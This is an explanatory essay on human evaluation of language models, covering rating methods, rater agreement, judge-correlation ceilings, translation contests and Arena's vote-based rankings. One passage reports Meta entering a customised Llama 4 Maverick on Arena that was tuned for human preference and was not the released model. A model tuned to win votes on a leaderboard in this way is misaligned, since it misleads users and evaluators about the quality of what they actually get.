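# Why human evaluation remains the gold standard for frontier language models, and why it is hard to scale

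## What human evaluation is and why it is called the gold standard

Human evaluation of a language model means that people read what the model has written and judge how good it is. A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. A computer can mark many tests of these models, such as multiple-choice exams, sums with a single answer, or programs that either run or crash. But most of what people ask a model for, such as a condolence letter or a summary of a doctor's appointment, has no answer key, so someone has to read the result. For frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, developers and researchers still check their automated measures against human judgments.

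A gold standard is a measure used to check other measures. It may contain errors and still be the best reference available. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans*, describe human evaluation as the accepted gold standard for language models, then list common flaws and confusion in how it is carried out. Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) are more cautious, writing that people often assume human evaluation of generated text is a gold standard, but that doing it effectively remains an open research problem.

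### One item, judged in three ways

Suppose a user types: "Write a note to my neighbour Ruth. Her dog's barking keeps me awake at night. We get on well and I'd like to keep it that way." The model produces two versions. Note A reads: "Hi Ruth, your dog has been barking a lot at night and I'm struggling to sleep. Could we have a chat about it? Happy to help if I can." Note B reads: "Dear Ruth, your dog's barking keeps me awake. Please keep the dog indoors after 10 p.m. from tonight. Thank you for your cooperation."

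The prompt and its two outputs make up one item. The person who judges it, the rater, might do so in any of these ways:

| Method | What the rater does | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each note from 1 to 5 for overall quality | 4 | 3 |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of the two | Better | Worse |
| Rubric (a written list of criteria) | Checks whether the note mentions the barking, asks for a definite change and stays friendly | 2 of 3: no definite change | 2 of 3: not friendly |

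Each judgement the rater records is a human label. The labels here don't fully agree, even though they all come from one imaginary person reading the same two notes. Note A gets the higher rating and wins the pairwise comparison, but the notes tie on the rubric because it gives equal weight to a definite request and a friendly tone. The rubric's writer chose that weighting, perhaps without noticing.

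Popp and colleagues found something similar when they had people judge the same eight texts, two from each of four models, by four methods: direct rating, pairwise comparison, picking the best and worst of a set, and answering yes or no to whether a text met a criterion. GPT-4 came first and Mistral-7B last under every method. Pairwise comparison ranked Luminous Base above Llama-2-70B, while the other methods ranked it below. This difference could be due to chance, since only five people used each method. The researchers estimated that a proper comparison of the four models would take 32 raters with direct rating and 299 with pairwise comparison.

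### Three kinds of question

The value of a rater's verdict depends on the question, and a question whose answer can be checked formally doesn't need a rater. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. No rater could read a proof that long, but the formal check made it unnecessary to do so. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the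 proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had checked it.

People did keep one job. A computer can confirm that the code proves a certain formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Here, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how this step can go wrong on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He gives a few lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. The code compiles all the same. He also reports that OpenAI released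 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and that in around 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had never claimed that it did.)

Other questions have no formal check but do have a professional standard, such as whether a clause protects the tenant or whether the summary of a consultation leaves out the symptom that matters. A lawyer or a doctor can answer and give reasons, but can also be mistaken, because these questions have right and wrong answers. A label from an expert rater, someone with professional training in the field, is therefore evidence, and its value depends on who gives it. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2021) discusses a study in which professional translators carefully assessed machine translations. Ratings from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, predicted the professionals' judgements less well than some automatic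 scores did.

Other qualities, such as being funny or moving, consist in how people respond, so a reader's laughter is part of what the evaluator is measuring. A program might learn to predict that laughter, but its predictions would still have to be checked against people's responses. Any one reader may be untypical, and inter-rater agreement, the degree to which different raters give the same judgement, is often low for these qualities. Low agreement about a translation suggests that somebody has made a mistake, whereas low agreement about a joke may just mean that people have different senses of humour.

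Many everyday items raise several of these questions at once. Anyone can check the notes to Ruth against the prompt for invented facts. A lawyer could say whether a ban on barking after 10 p.m. has any basis in local rules. Whether the notes are friendly depends on how Ruth would take them, which the rater has to guess.

### Why word-overlap scores did not replace people

Human ratings are trusted partly because the alternatives have a poor record. Reiter (2026) recalls in *NLG Evaluation* that none of the 25 papers at a leading conference on text generation in 1990 contained a structured quantitative test. By 2010, two automatic scores had effectively become standards in the wider field, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, and human evaluation had become unusual at its main conferences. Researchers in text generation, however, insisted on human judgements, usually ratings on a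 short (Likert) scale or rankings of several texts.

BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and short runs of words an output shares with a reference text, usually written by a person. Their weakness is that this overlap doesn't reliably reflect meaning. For example, if the reference is "Could you keep the dog in at night?", the output "Would you mind bringing him inside after dark?" makes the same request but shares only one word with it. The output "Could you keep the dog up at night?" shares seven of the reference's eight words but asks for roughly the opposite.

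Researchers tested whether this matters in practice by correlating the scores with human judgements. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter gathered 284 such correlations from 34 papers. He applied the standard of a German institute that assesses medical treatments, which essentially accepts a substitute measure only if it correlates at 0.70 or more with the outcome that matters. BLEU mostly met that standard for ranking whole translation systems, but its correlations were poor for individual translations and for other kinds of generated text.

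BLEU's correlation with human rankings also varied widely. In one annual series of translation contests, the correlation for German-to-English news was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English to German in 2009 it was −0.43, which means that people tended to give worse rankings to systems with higher BLEU scores. A researcher with a new system had no good way of knowing whether BLEU would agree with human rankings that year.

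Language models add a further difficulty because, as Reiter points out, their text can be as good as the human reference or better, and closeness to the reference is then no longer a virtue. In *QQJ*, Veysi, Shamsinejadbabaki and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.31 between these word-overlap scores and expert ratings of model-written text. They still call human judgement the reference standard, despite its cost and the disagreement among raters. All these comparisons judge automatic scores by their agreement with human raters, so they show that BLEU is a poor substitute for raters but cannot show that the raters were right.

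### The argument for keeping people

Behind the phrase "gold standard" lies an argument with three premises:

1. The quality of open-ended output has no independent check, such as a proof checker or an answer key.
2. An automatic measure of that quality therefore earns trust by agreeing with people.
3. Agreement on one generation of models may not carry over to the next, so someone must check it again when models change.
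4. Therefore evaluation cannot drop people.

BLEU's swings from year to year are good evidence that automatic metrics need rechecking. Careful researchers now also check that an automatic evaluator agrees with people before they trust it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical procedure for deciding when a language model may replace human raters, for instance to score other models' outputs. The procedure itself requires a modest set of examples that people have labelled.

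The conclusion is only that people must label some items from time to time. It doesn't imply that they must label most items or that they judge well.

Evidence could weaken the argument at each step. If developers could measure results directly, such as whether people who consulted a health chatbot went on to get the right treatment, they would have an independent check on open-ended quality (premise 1). Findings that raters contradict one another or reward the wrong things weaken the claim that agreement with people is a reason for trust (premise 2), because matching an unreliable reference proves little. A model judge that predicted experts' verdicts better than ordinary raters do would also weaken that claim, at least for ordinary raters. The need to recheck (premise 3) would end if judges that people had validated on older models stayed as accurate on newer ones. Establishing that would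 require more human labels, though perhaps none would be needed afterward. The number of labels a model judge saves affects what human evaluation costs more than whether the conclusion is true.

The argument is almost impossible to dispute when the question is whether a text is funny or moving, because only people's responses could settle it. It is easier to challenge where a professional standard applies, because a bad translation or a missed symptom has consequences that someone could in principle measure.

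### Reiter's objection: the wrong human evaluation

In *High Quality Human Evaluation of NLG*, Reiter (2021) agrees that automatic scores need checking against people, but disputes that the usual human ratings deserve to be the check. He draws a comparison with medicine. Doctors testing a drug may measure the amount of virus in patients' blood because it is quicker than waiting to see how long they live, but they should do so only where the amount of virus closely tracks survival. BLEU and a crowdworker's score out of five are both substitutes of this kind. The crowdworker's score records an opinion about a text, when what usually matters is whether the text helped anybody. Such ratings can be reliable (consistent) without being valid (measuring what the researcher wants to know).

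On this view, the evidence against BLEU is incomplete. Of the 34 papers in Reiter's review, only one compared the scores of whole systems with how well people performed a task, and none looked at effects on real users.

Reiter's group tested a program that wrote personalised letters urging smokers to quit, in a randomised trial with 2,500 people. A simple fixed letter worked just as well, which a panel rating the letters for clarity could not have found out. For language models, Reiter singles out a 2026 study of health queries. The models did well when researchers gave them a written scenario or had another model play the patient, but much worse when real people asked the questions, often in a confused way.

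Reiter (2024) considers ratings and rankings the cheapest and quickest methods of human evaluation, but not very good once texts approach human quality. Annotation, in which readers mark each error in a text, costs more but tells the researcher more, and he uses it by default. He considers measuring real-world impact the best method and the hardest. Some of his group's annotation work used computer-written basketball reports. One report credited Memphis with a strong first half, outscoring Phoenix 59–42, but the match data showed Phoenix ahead 52–46 at halftime. A reader scoring the text for readability could miss that error. Finding such errors took three raters who knew the sport, at about $30 for each 300-word report.

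In *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation*, Reiter concludes that model judges can replace most ratings by crowdworkers and students and some annotation by experts, but not measurements of real-world impact.

The objection seems right about crowdworkers judging work that has professional standards, since their ratings in the translation study were less reliable than even some automatic scores. But it is hard to put into practice. Reiter himself grants that academics cannot feasibly run real-world trials of this kind. Companies can run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old, but they tend to keep the results private. These tests also most often measure user satisfaction, which is still opinion, although it comes from people who use the product. And when a text is meant to be funny or moving, raters' opinions are nearly the same as the outcome, provided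 the raters resemble the intended audience.

Evaluation still needs people, but as users whose lives the text affects rather than as judges who score it. For the two notes, we would measure whether the dog goes quiet and whether Ruth still says hello.

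## How far human raters agree, and which humans are asked

Few evaluators can find out how Ruth reacted to a note, so most settle for raters' opinions. A second rater might well prefer Note B because it asks for something definite. Such disagreement matters if evaluators trust automatic measures because they match human judgments. A measure can match those judgments only as far as the raters agree with one another, and the result will depend on who the raters are.

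### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure, percentage agreement, is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can mislead because raters agree on some items by luck, particularly when nearly every item deserves the same label. For example, two people labeling notes as friendly or unfriendly are likely to agree by luck more often on ten notes that are almost all friendly than on a mixed batch of ten.

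| | Friendly batch | Mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose "friendly" | 8 | 4 |
| Both choose "unfriendly" | 0 | 4 |
| They differ | 2 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| All 20 labels, friendly / unfriendly | 18 / 2 | 10 / 10 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 18.9% | 52.6% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.06 | 0.62 |

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the friendly batch, two labels drawn at random from the 20 would differ with probability 2 × 18/20 × 2/19, or 18.9%. The raters differed on 20% of the notes, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.189, or about −0.06. Alpha is this low because the raters never agreed that a note was unfriendly, even though they agreed on 80% of the notes. When raters give scores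 instead of labels, alpha can also count a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

When raters give scores, researchers often report the correlation between them, which ignores how strict each rater is. If one rater always scores exactly a point below another, their correlation is 1 although they never give the same score. This difference doesn't matter for ranking models if both raters score all of them, but it can affect whether a model reaches a pass mark.

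### The ceiling on any judge

Disagreement among raters also limits how well anything else can agree with them. The limit follows from treating each score as the sum of *T*, the average score that a very large number of similar raters would give the item, and an error that varies from rater to rater. A single rater's reliability, *R*₁, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from *T*. It is also the expected correlation between two such raters.

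Set the total variance of one rater's scores at 1. Then *T* contributes *R*₁ and error contributes 1 − *R*₁. Averaging the scores of *k* raters leaves *T* as it was and divides the error variance by *k*, so long as the raters err independently. The reliability of the panel's average is therefore

*R*ₖ = *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + (1 − *R*₁)/*k*) = *kR*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁)

which is the Spearman–Brown formula. Now take a perfect judge, one that gives every item exactly its *T*. Its covariance with the panel's average is the variance of *T*, because the errors have nothing to do with *T*. Dividing by the two standard deviations leaves the square root of (variance of *T* ÷ variance of the average), which is √*R*ₖ. This judge makes no mistakes and still falls short of a correlation of 1, because the panel's average contains error that nobody could predict.

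Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the ceiling in a form that also works when some items have more ratings than others. Cumlin checked the estimate on ratings of speech, films and music by splitting the raters into two groups. If the estimate is right, its square should match the correlation between the groups. Both figures were 0.73 for films. The worst match, on a set of speech clips, was 0.26 against 0.30. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling.

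Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, estimates that one expert's coherence scores for news summaries have a reliability, *R*₁, of 0.559. The average of three such experts' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.559 / (1 + 2 × 0.559), or 0.79. The square root of that, 0.89, is the highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach with the average. This ceiling would be 0.75 with one expert and 0.96 with ten. A judge that correlates at 0.80 with the three experts is therefore closer to the maximum than it seems, because the maximum is 0.89 rather than 1.

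The ceiling also depends on how much the items vary in quality. If the summaries had half the variance in true coherence and the experts' errors stayed the same, *R*₁ would drop to 0.39 and the ceiling for three experts to 0.81. Evaluators of frontier models should expect a similar effect, because as models get closer in quality, rater error makes up a larger share of the difference between their scores, even if the raters are as careful as before.

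### Two panels, one set of summaries

The coherence scores come from the dataset described in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). It contains summaries of 100 news articles by each of 16 computer programs, 1,600 in all. Two panels scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The expert panel had three members, who had all written about summarisation in academic papers or a student thesis. The crowd panel had five people per summary, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks and earned about $12 an hour.

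At first the experts agreed with one another slightly less than the crowdworkers did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. The experts then reviewed their largest disagreements while seeing one another's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. The formula behind the ceiling of 0.89 assumes that the experts' errors are independent, but after this second round they were not, so the ceiling is probably too high.

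The experts' and crowdworkers' average scores had a correlation close to zero. One summary described a palace guard's fall as "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since its facts were right, while the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency.

Narayanan used the same ratings to test a model judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It scored each of the 1,600 summaries once, and Narayanan correlated its scores with each panel's average.

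| Quality scored | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same scores would make this judge look fairly good to a researcher who had only the expert ratings, and useless to one who had only the crowd ratings.

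The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge's weakness doesn't explain the gap. Narayanan also tried smaller versions of the model. From the smallest version to the largest, a 64-fold increase in size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never went above about 0.05. The ceiling for the crowdworkers' coherence ratings is 0.91, slightly above the experts' because there were five crowdworkers. The judge reached 0.03, so noise among the crowdworkers doesn't explain the gap either.

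The crowd's ratings were therefore reliable, but not valid for comparing the programs, which is the dataset's purpose. Differences between programs accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average scores but about 1% in the crowd's, which is no more than chance would produce. Correcting for rater noise would not have exposed the problem, because both panels look sound by that test.

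It is unclear what the crowdworkers were agreeing on. The choice of article accounted for only 11% to 16% of the variation in their scores, and the length of the summary for almost none. A clerical error could produce this pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another but not with anyone else. Narayanan checked the data by recomputing agreement within each panel, which would not reveal such an error.

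Even without that possibility, the study used only one dataset, and its model judges all came from one family and were small and old by late 2026. The panels also followed different procedures, because only the experts had a second round. Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. The study shows that one panel cannot substitute for the other, but not which of them was right.

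*LongEval* (2023) reports a more direct test of who is right, in which raters had to spot errors that researchers had inserted into summaries. Crowdworkers answered a yes-or-no question correctly 62% of the time, while freelancers with professional writing experience did so 90% of the time. The freelancers also agreed with one another far more, scoring 0.71 against the crowdworkers' 0.15 on a chance-corrected measure similar to alpha. On this task, at least, the crowdworkers' disagreement reflected mistakes.

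### Professionals and crowdworkers in translation

Machine translation researchers had met the same problem some years earlier. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest in which people judge the competing systems. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rescore entries from the 2020 contest. The translators marked every error in a passage, and the researchers counted 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones.

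Crowdworkers in the contest ranked a human translation last of nine for Chinese-to-English, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. The crowdworkers compared each output with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original, so the difference could be due to the method as much as to the raters.

A second exercise allows a better comparison because professionals and crowdworkers used the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and the two human translations second and seventh, with all ten entries scoring between 4.83 and 5.11. The professionals gave the human translations 4.34 and 4.29 and the best machine translation 4.03. Each passage received three ratings from professionals and one from crowdworkers, so the professionals' averages should be steadier, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why the human translations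 came top. In the English-to-German test, linguists had reworded one human translation as freely as they could. Crowdworkers ranked it fifth, while professionals ranked it third, behind only the other human versions. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers favour literal translations because they are easier to rate.

Reiter's complaint about crowdworkers is based on this study. To know whether cheap ratings are an acceptable substitute for careful ones, an evaluator has to pay for some of both.

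WMT has since moved away from ordinary crowdworkers. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the organisers describe their raters as professional annotators. Some were translators with up to 25 years of experience, but the raters for three language pairs included university researchers and students, and for six others the organisers used what they call a "paid expert crowd" of native speakers. Two people scored each passage, and all the raters for a language also completed one common task so that the organisers could estimate how strict each rater was.

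WMT25 also published an automatic ranking before the human one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that the human ranking would be more reliable and replace it. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but did considerably worse than the top systems when people judged it. For 2026, WMT planned to drop the automatic preview and have people judge every entry except obviously broken ones (WMT, 2026). The resulting dataset contains 102,060 annotated items from 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

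Professional raters still disagree with each other. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method WMT adopted that year, in which a rater sees several translations side by side, marks the errors in each one and gives it a score from 0 to 100. In the main experiment, with English-to-Japanese translations, two professional translators scoring the same translation differed by 20 points on average when they saw one translation at a time, and by 17 when they saw three. Rating three at a time was also faster, taking 54 seconds per passage instead of 78.

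Raters agree even less about where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares separate rounds of human error marking on the same translations and finds an overlap of at most 0.51, where 1 means identical marks. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol whose raters caught 90% of the errors that WMT raters had marked. The WMT raters had marked only 21% of the errors found under that protocol. Some of the extra marks may be matters of taste, but probably not all of them are. WMT nevertheless uses human error marks as the "gold standard" for programs that detect translation errors.

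The noise matters less when the goal is to rank systems, because much of it averages out over many passages. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a dependable ranking takes about 950 professional ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for literal translation.

### When disagreement is not error

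The ceiling formula treats disagreement as error around a true score, which doesn't fit matters of taste such as humour. Suppose ten people score two jokes out of 5. The first gets ten 3s, and the second gets five 5s and five 1s. Both average 3, but only the second was very funny to anyone. Barbara Plank (2022) calls such disagreement "human label variation". Both Plank and Yixin Nie et al. (2020), whom Narayanan cites, argue that researchers should treat disagreement as information instead of averaging it away.

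Groups of people can also differ systematically. In the DICES dataset, 123 people rated a chatbot's responses for safety. In an earlier analysis, Narayanan found that demographic groups differed more in how readily they called a response unsafe than in which responses they called unsafe. Ratings from such groups could still correlate highly, because correlation doesn't measure how strict each group is. A majority vote would then reflect the standard of whichever group the researchers had recruited more of.

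A single rater may also find more than one answer reasonable, which Luke Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy. For example, the line to Ruth in Note A, "Could we have a chat about it?", may or may not count as asking for a change. A rater who could accept either answer but has to tick one chooses more or less at random, and a model judge that ticks the other is marked wrong. One remedy is to let raters tick every answer they would accept.

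When the translators in the Zouhar experiment scored the same translation twice, their two scores differed by 8 to 14 points on average, so a good part of the gap between translators is inconsistency rather than a difference in standards. Asking some raters the same question twice is an easy way to tell the two apart, since a real difference in taste should appear both times.

A developer has to release one version of a model to everybody, and a ranking has to put something first, so the ratings must eventually become a single number. That number need not be an equal average of the available raters. For humour, a developer might weight the raters to match the product's users. For safety, it might use the strictest group's ratings, on the grounds that a harmful answer is worse than an overcautious one. Averaging all the raters equally is also a choice about whose judgement counts, though people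 rarely discuss it as one.

Anyone who wants to make that choice deliberately needs the separate ratings, but few datasets provide them. Narayanan examined 13 datasets that researchers use to check model judges, and only SummEval had the data needed to compare two panels item by item. Two others, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, collect up to five ratings per item but publish only the three that agree most, which makes their raters look more consistent than they were.

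## Volunteer votes: how Arena ranks models by human preference

Arena is a website where anyone can compare language models for free. It combines the preferences of unpaid visitors into one rating per model. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena.

In December 2023, Arena had about 130,000 votes on some 40 models, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. LMArena (2025) reported over 3 million votes by May 2025. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, about 50,000 more votes than Arena (2026) had reported four days earlier. Arena also has leaderboards for web search, questions about images and documents, website building, image and video generation, and agents, which are models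 that use software tools to carry out longer tasks.

### From a prompt to a vote

Suppose a visitor types the request for a note to Ruth. The site sends it to two models and shows the two notes side by side without naming the models. The visitor picks the better note or declares a tie, and only then learns which model wrote each one. Votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the rankings, as Arena's *FAQ* explains, and neither do votes from visitors who chose the two models themselves. After each vote, the site picks a new pair of models.

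Arena also collects votes from people who came to chat with a single model. It has turned 10% of those chats into anonymous comparisons since March 2026 and began counting the results in May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These comparisons tend to involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding.

The voter usually wrote the prompt, which is an advantage over hired raters. Ruth's neighbor can judge better than a stranger which note would suit her. But the neighbor votes before Ruth has read either note, so the vote is still only an opinion.

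### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins is a poor measure of its quality, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a rating, *R*, and predicts every result from the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is 0.562, and A should win 1/1.562, or 64%, of the votes. A 10-point lead gives 51.4%. The predicted shares depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change them.

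A computer calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. The calculation puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. These ratings predict that A would win 76% of votes against C, even though no votes have compared the two directly. If A then wins only 60 of 100 votes against C, no set of ratings matches all three results exactly, so the calculated ratings are a compromise among them.

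The site originally used Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo adjusts two ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend partly on the order of the games. In December 2023, LMSYS switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes together, because it gave much more stable ratings.

### How many votes it takes to tell two models apart

Suppose two models meet *n* times and A's true win rate is close to one half. Chance makes A's share of the votes vary with a standard error of about 0.5/√*n*. By the usual 5% standard, a researcher calls the difference real only if that share is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true win rate must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. If *d* is the distance of the true win rate from one half, then

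*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√*n* = 1.4/√*n*, so *n* = 1.96/*d*²

The 1.96 in the last formula is 1.4 squared, and it matches the earlier 1.96 only by coincidence.

| Rating gap (points) | Better model's win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 100 |
| 35 | 55% | 780 |
| 14 | 52% | 4,900 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 19,300 |
| 1 | 50.1% | 950,000 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the votes needed to detect it, which is why human evaluation is so expensive when competitors are close. If reading two answers takes three minutes, detecting a 55% win rate takes 39 hours, and detecting a 10-point gap in Arena ratings takes 475 hours. Arena's volunteers give that time for free, but a developer who hires raters has to pay for it, and experts charge far more.

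These figures assume that the two models are compared directly, that there are no ties and that the votes are independent. Most of the evidence on Arena is indirect, because each model is compared with many others. Each model needs about twice as many votes as the table shows, or 19,000 for a 10-point gap, when its opponents are of similar strength and their ratings are already well known.

By the same arithmetic, a model with *m* votes has a 95% margin of error of about 680/√*m* points. The top model on a French-language board in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 179 votes, for which the formula predicts a margin of 51 points, close to the published 47. The model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th. Arena's current rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins a leaderboard, which still leaves a margin of about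 22 points.

The best models' scores are now much closer than that. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of another Gemini model. The models ranked 5th to 10th, all from Anthropic, were within 6 points of one another. Arena (2026) had over 3 million votes on software and IT questions, and the top two models in that category were 1 point apart.

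A 10-point gap often doesn't matter, since a user would prefer the better model's answer only slightly more than half the time. But a small average gap can come from a large difference on a few prompts. Arena classes 5.5% of its prompts as expert-level. If a model won 75% of the votes on those and exactly half on everything else, its overall win rate would be 0.055 × 0.75 + 0.945 × 0.50, or 51.4%, which is a lead of about 10 points. An evaluator who used only the expert prompts could detect the difference with about 30 votes instead of 9,500, provided the voters could tell which answer was right.

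### What Arena gives up for scale

Arena collects far more judgements than the WMT translation contest but has little control over them, whereas WMT's organisers choose their raters and texts.

Arena doesn't choose who votes. Visitors may vote repeatedly, within limits meant to stop manipulation, so an enthusiast who votes fifty times counts fifty times as much as someone who votes once. Those fifty votes also reflect one person's tastes, so they carry less information than fifty votes from different people. The mix of visitors changes too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian could have gained points over that period without improving.

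Arena doesn't choose the prompts either. Singh and colleagues say its users lean towards software developers, and note that a released sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. Many prompts are also repeats. When the researchers removed exact and near duplicates from the prompts their own models received between November 2024 and April 2025, the total fell by 20%.

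Arena can't make people read carefully. If one voter in five clicks at random, a true win rate of 51.4% appears as 51.2%, and the number of votes needed to detect it rises by 56%. More votes can make up for random clicking, but they can't correct the ranking if voters tend to prefer agreeable answers or are unable to check a legal claim.

Arena removes some of the bad data. In July 2025 it limited how often the most common prompts could count, which discarded around 10% of votes. It also removes conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name, which affects less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025 it has dropped voters whose choices look statistically arbitrary. Even after this filtering, the voters represent only Arena's users. Arena argues that its openness is a strength because good evaluation should reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just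 expert opinion". This argument is reasonable for the note to Ruth but weaker for a question about tenancy law.

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents by what happens during a session, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or has to ask again. This is closer to the kind of evidence Reiter wants, but these measures can also be flawed. One originally scored whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and getting things right the first time earned nothing. Arena changed the scoring in September 2026.

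### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has tidy headings and bullet points. Arena tries to separate this preference from the rest of a model's quality by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model, which it calls style control. With length alone, a simple version would be:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − *cx*)/400))

Here *x* measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and *c* is the number of points a unit of extra length is worth. Arena estimates *c* and the ratings from the same votes. Similar terms account for formatting.

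Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes the longer answer, and voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time. Without an adjustment for length, the wordier model would come out 70 points ahead. If longer answers win about 60% of votes across all models, the fit can attribute those 70 points to length and rate the two models equally. This works only because most models sometimes write the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one.

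The adjustment can also take away points a model has earned. A long answer may win because it includes a warning that the short one left out, and Arena can't tell from the votes alone whether people wanted the warning or just liked the length. Habits that Arena doesn't measure still affect the rating. The right correction may differ between uses. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for that leaderboard while it studied why.

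Arena has since used the same method on two other biases. In the comparisons it creates from ordinary chats, people favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if another model from the same company, or the model itself, had written the earlier part of the conversation. Since May 2026, the fit has included a term for each bias.

### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, but the version of Llama 4 Maverick that had competed on Arena was not the one people could download. Arena, then called LMArena, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the competing version "to optimize for human preference". The statement added that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version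 to the site and promised clearer rules.

The downloadable Maverick ranks 260th on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026. Newer models account for much of that low rank, but Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, also ranks eight places higher. At that level, eight places may amount to only a few points.

The votes for the model customised for Arena were real, since people did prefer its answers, but the rating was for a model nobody could use.

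### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later the same month, Singh and colleagues published an audit of Arena covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose that experience with their own submissions prompted the study.

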